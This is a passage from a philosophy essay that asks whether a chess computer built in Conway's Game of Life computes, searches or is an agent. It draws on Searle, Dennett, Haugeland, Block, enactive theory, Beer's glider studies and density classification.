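glider    glider    glider     1, 1 -> 1     0, 0 -> 0
glider    gap       gap        1, 0 -> 0     0, 1 -> 1
gap       glider    gap        0, 1 -> 0     1, 0 -> 1
gap       gap       gap        0, 0 -> 0     1, 1 -> 1

                               AND           OR
```

Both readings are correct for all possible inputs, so Chalmers's conditions do not exclude either. They are also almost equally simple.

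The rest of the machine puts some limits on the labels, because the output of one gate is the input of another. But an observer can swap all the labels at once. Here is the comparison of A and B under both readings:

```
              original labels           swapped labels

value of B    0000000000000010    2     1111111111111101   -3
value of A    0000000000000011    3     1111111111111100   -4
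result        1111111111111111   -1     0000000000000000    0
```

With the original labels, the circuit subtracts A from B, and the machine keeps the move with the higher score. With the swapped labels, the circuit subtracts A from B and then subtracts 1 more, since −3 − (−4) − 1 = 0, and the machine keeps the move with the lower number, as if the numbers were penalties. Both observers correctly predict that A will stay in the word that stores the best move.

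In Shagrir's own example, the function a gate computes depends on how one groups its physical states. The gate's signals can be high, medium or low. Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and any other pair gives a medium output. The gate computes AND if only high counts as 1, and OR if both high and medium do.

Shagrir argues that what the signals represent determines which function matters. Suppose two sensors both distinguish oranges from apples. One has two signal levels, and the other has three, two of which stand for oranges. Shagrir thinks scientists would say the sensors perform the same computation, and that they could say so only by considering what the signals represent.

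Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo reply that we should not choose between AND and OR, because a system's computational identity is more basic than either. Dewhurst identifies it with the physical mechanism that processes the signals, and Coelho Mollo with the full pattern of inputs and outputs across all three levels. Shagrir answers that the two sensors would then perform different computations merely because one has a distinction it never uses. Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside the gate must determine whether it computes AND or OR, but thinks a system's interactions with its surroundings can do this without any appeal to meaning.

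Piccinini's answer seems sufficient for a single gate in the Life chess machine, since the neighbouring circuits determine which reading of the gate fits the rest of the machine. But they do not determine whether the original labels or a complete swap is correct, because the swap relabels the neighbours too.

### Which steps are mistakes?

Observers who swap labels still agree that the machine is working properly, whereas the two observers in Dennett's footnote about Turing machines disagreed even about which steps were errors.

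Suppose the chess machine's subtraction circuit has a design flaw that makes it give the wrong answer for one rare pair of values. Two observers who always agree about the state of every cell can still disagree about which program the machine is running. One says it is running the ordinary program on a faulty circuit. The other says it is correctly running a program that makes an exception for that pair.

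The tests give different answers in this case. Chalmers's conditions favour the program with the exception, because the machine follows it every time. Piccinini's favour the ordinary program, because the circuit's function is to subtract. Dennett held that such questions have no answer. People who look for algorithms inside neural networks face the same difficulty.

### Is it still chess?

The doubts about the exact program do not carry over to the claim that the machine plays chess. Take the word for the move from e2 to e4, in which the squares have the numbers 12 and 28. If an observer swaps every 0 and 1, the numbers become 51 and 35, which are d7 and d5:

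```
original     0000   001100   011100     e2 to e4
swapped      1111   110011   100011     d7 to d5
```

To apply this reading consistently, the observer has to renumber all the squares, which rotates the board 180 degrees. If the observer also calls the white pieces black and the black pieces white, the result is a mirror image of the original game, with the kings starting on the d-file instead of the e-file and Black moving first. Every capture still happens on the same move, and so does checkmate. The two observers disagree about whether the machine prefers high numbers or low ones, and whether a certain gate computes AND or OR, but both find a game with the structure of chess.

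Someone could also read the moves as the manoeuvres of two armies in a war game. If the war game has exactly the same rules, it is chess under another name. If it has different rules, the reading has to work for every position the machine's memory could hold, and there is no reason to expect that it will. Even if it did, that would not show that the machine isn't playing chess. Chalmers points out that one system can implement several automata at once, just as an ordinary computer can run several programs. Which automata the system implements doesn't depend on which one an observer chooses to talk about.

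So computation depends on an interpretation in a limited sense. *Computation in Context* (2024) defends the view that a system computes only relative to a scheme for labelling its states, but that there can be good reasons to use one scheme rather than another. In the chess machine, one such reason is that the word for the best move determines how the stored board changes, whatever anyone calls it.

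Searle would not accept that this makes the process a computation. He allowed that scientists could discover a pattern of events in a brain with the same structure as a running program, but insisted that the pattern becomes a computation only when somebody interprets it as one. This leaves little to dispute about the chess machine. Searle can accept that it has separate parts holding the two values, that these values determine which move it stores, and that different values would have led to a different move. These facts do not depend on an observer, and they are what most people mean by saying that a machine has compared two moves. His better-known argument, that running a program is not enough for understanding, is a more serious obstacle to calling the machine an agent.

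## The case that computing is not enough for agency

Searle usually illustrated his argument about understanding with Chinese writing, but in a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he used chess instead. A man who doesn't know the game is locked in a room. People pass him symbols that mean nothing to him, and he looks up in a rule book which symbols to pass back. Because those symbols stand for good moves, he wins. Searle said that anyone outside who takes the man for a chess player is mistaken. He argued that if following the program in the rule book doesn't make the man understand chess, running it doesn't make a computer understand chess either.

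Someone can agree that the Life chess machine computes its moves, and that the values of A and B determine which move it stores, but still deny that anything on the grid wants to win.

The usual reply is that the man is only a part, like the machine's processor, and that the whole room plays chess. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and leave the room, and he still wouldn't know when he had captured a queen. This works well against anyone who thinks a person must understand whatever he carries out. It is weaker against someone who separates the player from whatever runs the player, since nobody expects a single Life cell to know chess.

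### Borrowed meaning

The chess room argument relies on Searle's distinction between intrinsic and derived meaning. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, whereas the shopper's wish for milk, Searle thought, is about milk whether or not anybody interprets it. On this view, everything in the Life chess machine has derived meaning. The binary word 0000001100011100 means e2 to e4 because a designer chose the code, and 3 counts as better than 2 because the designer wanted a program that wins.

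The swap of labels described earlier supports Searle less than it seems to. It lets an observer read the scores as penalties, but it does not reverse the goal, because the moves tend towards checkmating the other side on both readings. An observer who assumed that each side was trying to get itself checkmated would predict terrible moves and nearly always be wrong. The machine's behaviour therefore settles which outcome it steers towards, but not whether that outcome matters to the machine or only to the people who set it up.

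Dennett answered in *The Intentional Stance* that human meaning is derived too. He described a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and is moved to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, trips the same mechanism. Accepting that coin was a mistake in the United States, but it is correct in Panama if the new owner chose the machine to take quarter-balboas, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

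Most people accept this about drinks machines but think their own thoughts are different. Dennett imagined someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to look after the capsule they hibernate in. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and bargain with other robots, and it may form plans its builder never thought of. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are merely derived because it exists to serve the sleeper, then ours are derived too, because natural selection built our bodies to serve our genes. In *Kinds of Minds*, he argued similarly that a shopping list held in memory gets its meaning from its role in the shopper's life, much as a paper one does.

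One can object that natural selection has no thoughts, and so can't give meaning to anything else. Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore made a related point with a parody, asking why a story about Mother Nature's reasons should justify more in biology than a story about Father Erosion and the Tree Fairy does in ecology. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, replied that biologists need reasons that nobody ever had, because without them they could no longer say that an eagle's wings are for flying.

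Dennett's argument makes it hard to hold that a system can't have goals of its own just because it was designed, but it doesn't follow that every designed system has them. Unlike the chess machine, Dennett's robot has to keep itself and its passenger going for centuries.

### Could the machine be committed to the rules?

John Haugeland agreed with Dennett that patterns can be real, but in *Pattern and Being* (1993) he argued that finding one takes more than a short description that predicts successfully. A chess piece is a bishop because it moves along diagonals in a game where other pieces have their own roles, not because of how someone carved it. Recognising it as a bishop means holding it to that rule.

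Haugeland wrote that whether something is recognised correctly must depend on the thing itself, although "the criteria of correctness are induced from above". This requirement excludes a game read into random flickering. A member of an online reading group on the paper (Streetlight 2016, *Reading for Feburary*) gave a similar case, in which each ring of a phone stands for the next move in a game somebody has planned in their head. The Life chess machine easily meets the requirement.

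Haugeland's stricter demand concerns whoever does the recognising. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes his later book *Having Thought* (1998), where he separates two kinds of skill. Mundane skills include telling a bishop from a rook and moving the pieces. Constitutive skills are used to notice whether the results fit the rules of the game. Suppose a spectator sees White's bishop on c1, a dark square, and a few moves later sees what seems to be the same bishop on a light square. The two observations conflict only for someone who insists that a bishop must stay on squares of one colour, and who therefore looks again and discovers that it was the other bishop.

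Sometimes the standard is at fault instead. Astronomers kept Newton's laws when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and found Neptune, but they eventually gave the laws up after Mercury strayed too. As one of the forum's readers explains, Haugeland thought that no rule could determine which to do. In his words, "Adopting a stance is taking a stand." A committed person refuses to ignore the conflict and either resolves it or gives up the game.

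To see how the Life chess machine compares, suppose that a stray glider changes one bit of the stored move:

```
chosen      0000   001100   011100     e2 to e4
damaged     0000   001100   011101     e2 to f4
```

The rules of chess don't allow a pawn to move from e2 to f4. If an accident led a simple program to choose that move, it would make the move and start searching for Black's reply. A programmer could easily add a routine that checks each move against the rules and repeats the search if the move is illegal. The machine would then have something like a constitutive skill. But if another accident altered the checking routine so that it allowed e2 to f4, the machine would play the new game as steadily as the old one, because it has no further standard by which the change would be a loss.

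The programmer could add a second routine to check the first, and so on. Haugeland would say that this doesn't supply what is missing. He complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". In *remissão referencial*, an extract on tools, Haugeland (2013) makes a similar point about animals. A person who scratches graffiti with a screwdriver misuses it, even if it scratches well, but "An ape could not misuse a stick, no matter what it did." Misuse requires a standard of proper use, and the ape has none for sticks. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Haugeland, adds that rules have a social side. The Life chess machine plays both colours, so it has no opponent who could object to the pawn on f4.

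None of this suggests that cells are the wrong material. If commitment is a matter of how a system is organised, some configuration of Life could have it, because Life can run any program. But nothing in Dennett's example indicates that a chess program has commitment.

Haugeland's standard may also be too strict for people. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that he treats constitutive rules as correct by definition. If rationality is a constitutive rule for beliefs, as diagonal movement is for bishops, then inconsistent beliefs should be impossible, yet almost everyone has some. A player who blunders would raise the same difficulty. Haugeland needs a standard that a believer can violate and still count as a believer. Once he allows that, it is less clear why a machine that usually plays sensibly should fail to meet the standard.

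In his 1993 reply, Dennett admitted that he had mixed up the elements of a pattern with its features, and that "mild realism" had been at least a tactical mistake as a name for his view. But he said that by recognition he had meant only telling things apart and reacting differently to them. A reader can recognise the word "boat" without recognising the letter b, and doesn't have to defend a rule to do it. Circuits on the Life grid recognise things in this minimal sense. The reply defends Dennett's account of patterns fairly well, but it doesn't address Haugeland's claim that a player, as opposed to a pattern of play, must be able to care about getting the game right.

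### Norms of the system's own

Enactive theorists, who trace the mind back to the way living things keep themselves going, try to explain where such caring comes from. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), lay down three conditions for a genuine agent. Under individuality, the system must mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line. Interactional asymmetry requires it to be a source of activity and not just something that events happen to. Normativity requires it to regulate that activity by norms of its own, so that it can fail by its own standards. They test the conditions on a series of cases:

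| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes |
| Bacterium steering by its metabolic needs | yes | yes | yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent in these interactions. The person with the tremor is an agent in other ways, but the tremor is not an action.

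Asymmetry is the hardest of the three to define. Spending energy won't do as a test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor will statistics about what influences what, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it go through almost the same motions. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore write the interaction in two parts:

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

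Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. In the first line, each affects how the other changes, so the line doesn't single out either one. In the second, the system changes p, which stands for some of the conditions under which the two interact. The diver uses leg muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air. Gravity then takes over, but the diver caused the change. An agent makes such changes repeatedly, though not all the time.

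The Life chess machine meets these conditions poorly. Its builder decided where its boundary lies, and its parts do not produce one another. If debris destroys a gun, the rest of the machine doesn't replace it. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people give an artefact its identity, while an organism has an identity of its own.

Asymmetry is more doubtful. When the machine plays itself, the board is in its own memory and it has nothing outside to act on. It would have a stronger claim to asymmetry against an outside opponent, because each of its moves would change which replies are possible.

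The machine's greatest weakness is its norms, because White's defeat makes no difference to whether the guns keep firing. In most computer models of cells, the modeller decides what counts as death, for example by setting a minimum level of oxygen. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2026) calls this extrinsic viability and distinguishes it from intrinsic viability, where the limits follow from how a self-maintaining system holds itself together. Checkmate is like a modeller's death condition, because the programmer wrote down which positions count as lost.

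People also play chess without their lives depending on it. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, since they accept norms that belong to a psychological or cultural way of life and not directly to survival. But they insist that there must first be an individual to whom the norms belong. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this individual need not be alive, so the definition leaves room for artificial agents. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds the enactive notions of value and norm ambiguous. The chess machine illustrates part of the difficulty, since it is easy to see how a need to survive yields norms about food and poison, but much harder to see how it yields norms about chess moves.

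### The life and death of a glider

Enactive theorists took the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components whose interactions keep the network going. The usual example is a living cell, but the cognitive scientist Randall Beer proposed in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) that a glider could be a simple model. Under the game's rule, the present states of the glider's cells produce the states that rebuild the same pattern four generations later.

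Beer worked this out in detail in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014). He counted both the five on cells and the off cells next to them as part of the glider. The off cells form its boundary, and the pattern would fail if they came on at the wrong time. A glider has two shapes, a wedge and a rocket, which give 16 possible states when rotations and reflections are counted separately.

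Around the boundary lie 24 more cells, each on or off, which gives 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible surroundings. Beer put both shapes into every one of them, ran the rule for one generation and checked whether a glider was still there:

| Result after one generation | Wedge | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as if undisturbed | 8,320 | 15,456 |
| Same direction, but out of its usual sequence | 21,112 | 0 |
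| Reverses direction | 43,008 | 0 |
| Direction reflected | 0 | 7,040 |
| Destroyed | 16,704,776 | 16,754,720 |

Each shape survives in less than 0.5% of the surroundings. At least one survives in 93,788 of them, and both survive in 1,148.

Beer could also use the rule to explain each result. In one kind of reversal, for instance, a cell that is off has three neighbours within the glider that are on, so it would normally turn on. The reversal requires it to stay off, so a fourth neighbour, in the surroundings, must be on.

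The wedge can survive one generation in 72,440 cases. When Beer left the surroundings to change by the rule, it lasted a second generation in only 4,458 of them, and beyond the tenth in 2,241. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) then worked out every possible "life" of a glider on sufficiently small grids.

On this account, a glider has a boundary, and some surroundings are good for it and others bad without a programmer having specified which. A glider of five live cells therefore seems closer to agency than a chess computer made of trillions. The chess computer's gates also destroy gliders in large numbers, and Beer notes that every known technique he examined for redirecting a glider destroys the original and makes a new one.

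But the glider falls short of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions too. Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of the three, had argued that autopoiesis alone distinguishes survival from destruction but not better from worse. He thought a system must also be adaptive, meaning it regulates itself with respect to the limits of what it can survive. Beer answered that a glider's state does affect its prospects. A glider in its wedge shape can survive over three times as many surroundings as one in its rocket shape, so a disturbance that changes the glider's shape also changes what it can survive next.

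That gives the glider better and worse situations, but Di Paolo's point was about regulation. A glider in the rocket shape can't speed up its return to the wedge shape when trouble is near. On an empty grid, the rule also keeps the glider going forever without it having to do anything, whereas Jonas thought an organism has a goal precisely because it would stop existing if it stopped acting. Conor Doherty raised a similar doubt in an early exchange in The Observer, saying that a motionless block has no equivalent of a metabolism and is more like a rock.

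By Beer's reasoning, the chess machine's guns and eaters may be individuals like the glider, because they also keep restoring their own form. The machine would then contain many small self-maintaining patterns without being self-maintaining itself. Most of these patterns are probably fragile. *Resilient Life* (2020) reports that resilience was rare among a large number of such patterns disturbed in various ways.

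### Agency by degrees

Dennett would not have expected a definite answer about either the glider or the machine. When asked about definitions of computation in *The Computational Perspective* (2001), he advised ignoring them, and he said the same about definitions of life. He remarked that viruses are alive in some ways and not in others. In *Kinds of Minds*, he traced agency back to the first large molecules complex enough to do things instead of merely having effects. He held that our own, very different agency grew out of theirs by small steps.

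The chess machine can reasonably be called a partial agent, but it and the glider can't be ranked on a single scale of agency. The machine responds to differences between positions several moves ahead, while the glider has no foresight but does rebuild itself, which the machine can't do. Researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness numerically, and *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* uses automated search to look for patterns that combine robustness with something like sensing.

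### Does anything in Life avoid harm?

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett returned to Life to argue that determinism does not make everything inevitable. "Inevitable" means unavoidable, and he thought a deterministic world could contain things that avoid harm. On the Life grid, designers could build patterns that respond to approaching danger and so last longer than patterns that don't.

Dennett has a fictional sceptic, Conrad, raise the objection. Conrad argues that the automaton's rule and first generation already determine whether a danger will strike a pattern. Real avoidance, he says, would change the outcome. A pattern that survives was always going to survive, so it only appears to avoid the danger.

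Dennett asked what the outcome would change from, and what it would change to. Nobody can change the actual outcome, which is whatever happens, even in a world with chance. But people can change the outcome that somebody had reason to expect. If a ball is flying at your head and you duck, it was going to hit you in the ordinary sense that it would have hit you if you hadn't seen it coming. Ducking is avoidance because your eyes and muscles made the difference, even if physics fixed the whole episode long ago.

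This is a strong reply to Conrad, who asks for something that no creature in any world could do. It also applies to the chess machine, which can avoid checkmate in the same sense that you avoided the ball. Suppose the machine's search finds that a tempting capture allows checkmate, and it plays another move. If somebody had altered the stored evaluation of that line, the machine would have made the capture and lost.

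Haugeland and the enactive theorists can accept all of this, because their doubts were never about determinism. They would ask whether the harm the machine avoided would have been harm to the machine itself. Checkmate damages nothing on the grid, but a stray glider heading for the processor could destroy the machine, and the chess program cannot detect it. A different design might be able to. Spaceships are faster than gliders, so an outpost hit by debris could in principle send a spaceship to warn a gun in time for it to fire at the gliders that followed. That machine would be protecting the cells it is made of, whether or not it could play chess.

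## Is the search for a move a real feature of the system?

A machine can avoid checkmate without looking ahead if somebody has worked out the safe move beforehand and stored it. The Life chess machine could in principle work this way. It would make the same moves as a machine that searches, and an observer who treated it as a player trying to win would predict them equally well. So if the search is a real feature of the machine, something other than its moves must make it one.

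Much of the dispute over whether the machine is an agent depends on whether it really searches for a move. The search falls between the circuits' arithmetic, which few people deny, and the goal of winning, which many people deny.

### King and rook against king

A lookup table for the whole of chess would be impossibly large, but one for a simple ending is easy to build. Suppose White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. Each of the three pieces can stand on any of 64 squares, and it can be either side's turn:

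64 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 524,288 entries

Some of these positions are impossible, for example because two pieces share a square. A raw table keeps a line for them anyway, because the position can then serve as its own address. Take White's king on b6, the rook on h1, Black's king on a8 and White to move. In the numbering used earlier, the squares are 41, 7 and 56:

```
White king   rook     Black king   White to move
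  101001     000111     111000          0          = entry 336,880
```

Entry 336,880 holds the word for h1 to h8, which is checkmate. The machine reads the word and plays the move.

A search program finds the same move by generating possible positions, while the table machine generates none. White has 20 legal moves here, 14 with the rook and six with the king, and the program generates the position after each one. It then does the same for Black's replies, 26 in all. After the rook goes to h8, Black is in check and has no legal reply, so the program chooses that move. Unless it stops early, the program generates 46 positions, only one of which the game will reach.

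The builder can make the table smaller, because rotating or reflecting a position with no pawns makes no difference to the play. If every position is rotated or reflected so that Black's king stands in one triangle of ten squares, the table needs 10 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 81,920 entries. The machine now has to transform the board before it looks up the move and reverse the transformation on the move afterwards, but it still considers no alternatives.

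Many players combine the two methods, so a machine can search on one move and not on another. Dennett noted in MIT Technology Review (2007) that both the world champion Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, often had risks "precalculated", and that people and machines alike rely on memorised openings. Bobby Fischer proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row at the start of each game to make those openings nearly useless.

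### Block's argument

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup machine to argue that two systems can behave identically yet differ in an important way. He considered the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types in a teletype conversation. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers could in principle list all those in which the machine's replies make sense. The machine would then find a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and print the next line.

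Block imagined a machine that would reply sensibly to anything, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had come up with every clever remark in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

Block did not think a machine had to process information as we do to be intelligent. If we met Martians who behaved like us but processed information very differently, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, he objected to the machine because its way of processing information is unintelligent, not because it is unlike ours. Likewise, a chess program can search for a move without searching as people do.

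Block also gave a chess example, in which Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, copies the second's reply against the first, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones is certain to score one point from the two games, which is what an equal of theirs would expect to score. His moves are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them.

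Block added in a note that a lookup machine formed by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow from, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. So borrowing is not what counts against Jones and the lookup machine, and Block's argument differs from Searle's point about derived meaning. Block's argument would also apply to a chess lookup table that formed by chance on a random Life grid.

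The obvious objection to a lookup table is its size. Block considered an estimate of 10^1500 stored conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe, and replied that a claim about what intelligence *is* fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. An infinite Life grid has room for such a table, but looking up a move would be slow. Even if each of chess's 10^43 positions took only one cell, the table would be more than 3 × 10^21 cells across, and a signal from the middle would need over 10^21 generations to reach the edge. The search estimated earlier takes about 10^16 generations.

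Dennett's machine has some 10^13 cells, far too few to hold a full table. But it plays only against itself, and a recording of one 80-move game needs just 1,280 bits, so someone who watches a single game cannot rule out that the machine is replaying a recording.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The chess question doesn't depend on who is right, because someone could consider both chess machines intelligent, or neither, and still agree that one built 46 positions and the other built none.

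### What the intentional stance leaves out

From the intentional stance, we treat both machines as wanting to win and believing that the rook can give mate on h8, so we predict that they will play it there. The prediction is correct in both cases, so by the test of successful prediction, the player is as real a pattern in the table machine as in the search program. That may be right about the player, but it means that we cannot use the stance to determine whether there is a search.

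Dennett accepted long ago that behaviour alone doesn't make a system intelligent. Responding to an earlier version of the paper that Block presented in 1978, he objected that an intelligent system must produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described avoiding that explosion as the task of intelligence. According to Block, Dennett held the behavioural definition with this condition added. Block answered that a limit on how much a system searches is a condition on its internal processing, so Dennett had conceded the main point.

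Block was right about that. He also noticed that "averting" the combinatorial explosion could mean postponing it or avoiding it altogether. Plain minimax only postpones it, by stopping at a fixed depth. If intelligence required avoiding it altogether, the search program would not count as intelligent either, and people might not.

In his essay for MIT Technology Review, Dennett said that the search trees of Deep Blue and Kasparov, meaning all the positions each player explicitly evaluated, no doubt differed dramatically in shape. This comparison makes sense only if there is a fact about which positions each of them evaluated, even though nobody knew how Kasparov's brain evaluated them. So Dennett can call the search real, but only from the design stance.

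### Positions and time

One sign of search is that the machine, while choosing a move, creates positions in its memory that never occur on the board. It does this by applying moves to the current position. A table also encodes positions that never occur, but it doesn't create them during the choice. The rook table, for example, has lines for half a million positions, and a game visits a few dozen of them. An observer who can decode the search program's working memory will see the pieces change places there while the stored board stays the same.

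Another sign is that the work grows with the tree. With the earlier assumptions of 30 legal moves, 1,000 processor cycles per position and 8.4 × 10^8 generations per cycle, the final positions alone would take:

| Moves ahead, counting both sides | Final positions | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.5 × 10^13 |
| 2 | 900 | 7.6 × 10^14 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 2.3 × 10^16 |

A lookup table has no search depth to set, and looking up a position with 40 legal moves takes no longer than looking up one with five in the same part of the table.

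Timing can also reveal shortcuts. In the small tree described at the start, A is worth 3, and B has replies worth 2 and 9. A program that finds the 2 first can reject B without generating the other reply, because B is worth at most 2. If it finds the 9 first, it has to examine both. It plays A either way but takes longer in the second case.

Neither sign is conclusive, because a designer could make a table machine that produces positions for show, waits a suitable number of generations, and then plays the stored move. Ruling this out requires checking whether the move depends on the positions.

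### Changing a 2 to a 4

We can find out by intervening. Suppose we change the stored score of 2 to 4 while the program is working on the small tree. B's replies are now worth 4 and 9, so B is worth 4. That beats A's 3, and the program switches from A to B. The table machine for this tree contains only the instruction to play A. We could overwrite that instruction, but the machine has no stored score to change.

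Other changes have different effects. If the program examines all four replies, we get:

| Change to a stored score | A is worth | B is worth | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 becomes 4 | 3 | 4 | B |
| 9 becomes 90 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 5 becomes 1 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 2 becomes 4 and 3 becomes 5 | 5 | 4 | A |

The last line matters most because raising the 2 to 4 changes the move only if A's value is low enough, so the program must be comparing the two. The second-to-last line shows that the program also uses the lower-valued reply to A, since a program that used the higher one would give A a value of 3 there and still play A. Results like these identify the search method much more precisely than the moves do.

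If the program uses the shortcut, the intervention also changes which positions it generates. When the value is 2, the program rejects B at once and never generates the reply worth 9. When the 2 becomes 4, it can no longer reject B at once, so it generates and scores that reply. A machine that produced positions only for show would produce the usual ones and then play A.

The experimenter has to change the score after the program stores it and before the program uses it. Changing the score from 2 to 4 flips only two bits in memory, from 0000000000000010 to 0000000000000100, but each bit is spread over a great many Life cells, so the experimenter needs to know how the machine stores numbers. The contrived mappings discussed earlier fail this test because they give the experimenter no separate place where the 2 is stored. The same kind of experiment is possible on neural networks that play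 chess, where nobody wrote the search.

### Can cells search if each sees only eight neighbours?

Someone might object that the search machine is also a lookup machine. A Life cell's next state depends on nine cells, each on or off, so the whole rule fits in a table of 2^9 = 512 lines, which every cell follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that cellular automata allow no action at a distance, so no cell has access to the chess position, let alone to the positions that might follow it. Since no cell searches, the objector can ask what in the machine does.

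The objection is right about the cells, but a search is a process that involves many cells over a very long time, and no single part has to contain all of it. A Turing machine's table of instructions is also a lookup table. The two chess programs differ in how much each lookup determines. One lookup gives the finished move in the rook ending, while in the search program it determines only whether a single cell is on in the next generation, and the move depends on how an enormous number of these results combine.

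The builder of the Life chess machine gave it a central processor that brings the information together. Density classification tests whether local rules can answer a global question without such a processor. The automaton mentioned earlier, which turns a whole row the colour most of its cells had at the start, performs this task. Here the row is joined into a ring, and each cell sees only itself and three neighbours on either side, so no cell can count all the black and white cells as an ordinary computer could.

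The natural rule, in which each cell takes the majority colour in its neighbourhood, fails completely because black and white blocks form and the boundaries between them don't move.

Crutchfield and Mitchell (1995), in *The evolution of emergent computation*, reported that a simple evolutionary process can discover much better methods. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, describes the process. A rule for seven cells has 2^7 = 128 lines, so there are 2^128 possible rules. Each run started with 100 random rules and tested them on rings of 149 cells. The program kept the best 20, replaced the rest by combining pairs of those 20 and making a few random changes, and repeated this for 100 rounds.

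In 11 of the 300 runs, the best rules turned nearly everything one colour. In 280 runs, they did the same unless the ring contained a long enough block of the other colour, which then spread. In one of these rules, for example, eight white cells in a row were enough to turn the ring white. The remaining nine runs produced rules that use signals. Here are the scores of one rule of each kind on random starting rings:

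| Method | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour by default | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Spreading blocks | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Signals | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

A long ring is likely to contain a block of eight by chance, whichever colour is in the majority, so the block method fails on long rings. A method can therefore look sound within one range of sizes and prove unsound outside it. The same would happen in the rook ending on a nine-by-nine board. A search program would need new limits for the board, while a table would need 1,062,882 entries.

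### How the signals settle the question

The rule that scored 77.5% first sorts the ring into black and white blocks. A boundary with black on the left and white on the right stays still. At a boundary with white on the left, a checkerboard region opens up and spreads by one cell per step in both directions. Its two edges act as signals, one crossing the white block and the other crossing the black. The edge crossing the smaller block reaches the far side first, and the collision there creates a new signal that moves at three cells per step and catches the other edge.

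Suppose that the ring has one block of 80 black cells and one of 69 white cells. From the speeds of the signals, we can work out what happens:

| Step | Black | White | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 69 | 0 |
| 30 | 50 | 39 | 60 |
| 69 | 11 | 0 | 138 |
| 100 | 73 | 0 | 76 |
| 138 | 149 | 0 | 0 |

The white block disappears at step 69, when only 11 black cells are left. From then on, black gains three cells per step at one end and loses one at the other, until it fills the ring. If the white block had been larger than the black one, the same signals would have turned the ring white.

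The signals also explain the mistakes. In another evolved rule, the two edges move toward their targets at different speeds. Crutchfield and colleagues show this rule turning a ring white even though it had settled into 85 black cells and 64 white ones. The reason is obvious from the speeds but hard to see in the rule's 128 lines.

No rule of this kind gets every case right. Fukś (1997), in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, credits Land and Belew with the proof, published in 1995, that no two-state automaton can classify every row by density. He then shows that two rules can do it if one takes over from the other. Under the traffic rule, each 1 moves right if the next cell is 0. Under the majority rule, each cell takes the commonest value among itself and its two neighbours. On a ring of seven cells with four 1s:

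```
traffic rule      1 1 1 0 0 1 0
                  1 1 0 1 0 0 1
                  1 0 1 0 1 0 1
                  0 1 0 1 0 1 1
majority rule     1 0 1 0 1 1 1
                  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
                  1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

The traffic rule spreads the 1s out until only the more common value, 0 or 1, still appears in adjacent pairs, and the majority rule then spreads that value around the whole ring. As Crutchfield and colleagues point out, something outside the ring has to count the steps and switch the rules.

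Land and Belew's proof sets no such limit on the Life chess machine, because it applies to a rule that must work from every possible starting arrangement and spread the answer to every cell. The chess machine starts from an arrangement that somebody built for the job, and it stores its answer in one word of memory.

The ring compares blocks but generates no alternatives, so density classification isn't search. But it does show that cells responding only to nearby cells can together determine a property of the whole ring, and that the explanation is at the level of signals. If this is possible without a processor, the fact that a Life cell responds only to its neighbours is no reason to deny that the chess machine searches.

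### Structure that the automaton generates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computation in cellular automata as pretty much "in the eye of the beholder", since they have no tape and somebody has to interpret the cells. James Crutchfield's work on intrinsic computation leaves less room for interpretation. He looks for the structures that a system itself generates to store and process information before asking what anyone might use them for.

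Crutchfield and colleagues do this by identifying the regular regions with the method mentioned earlier and then filtering them out. In the evolved rule, this leaves only the signals.

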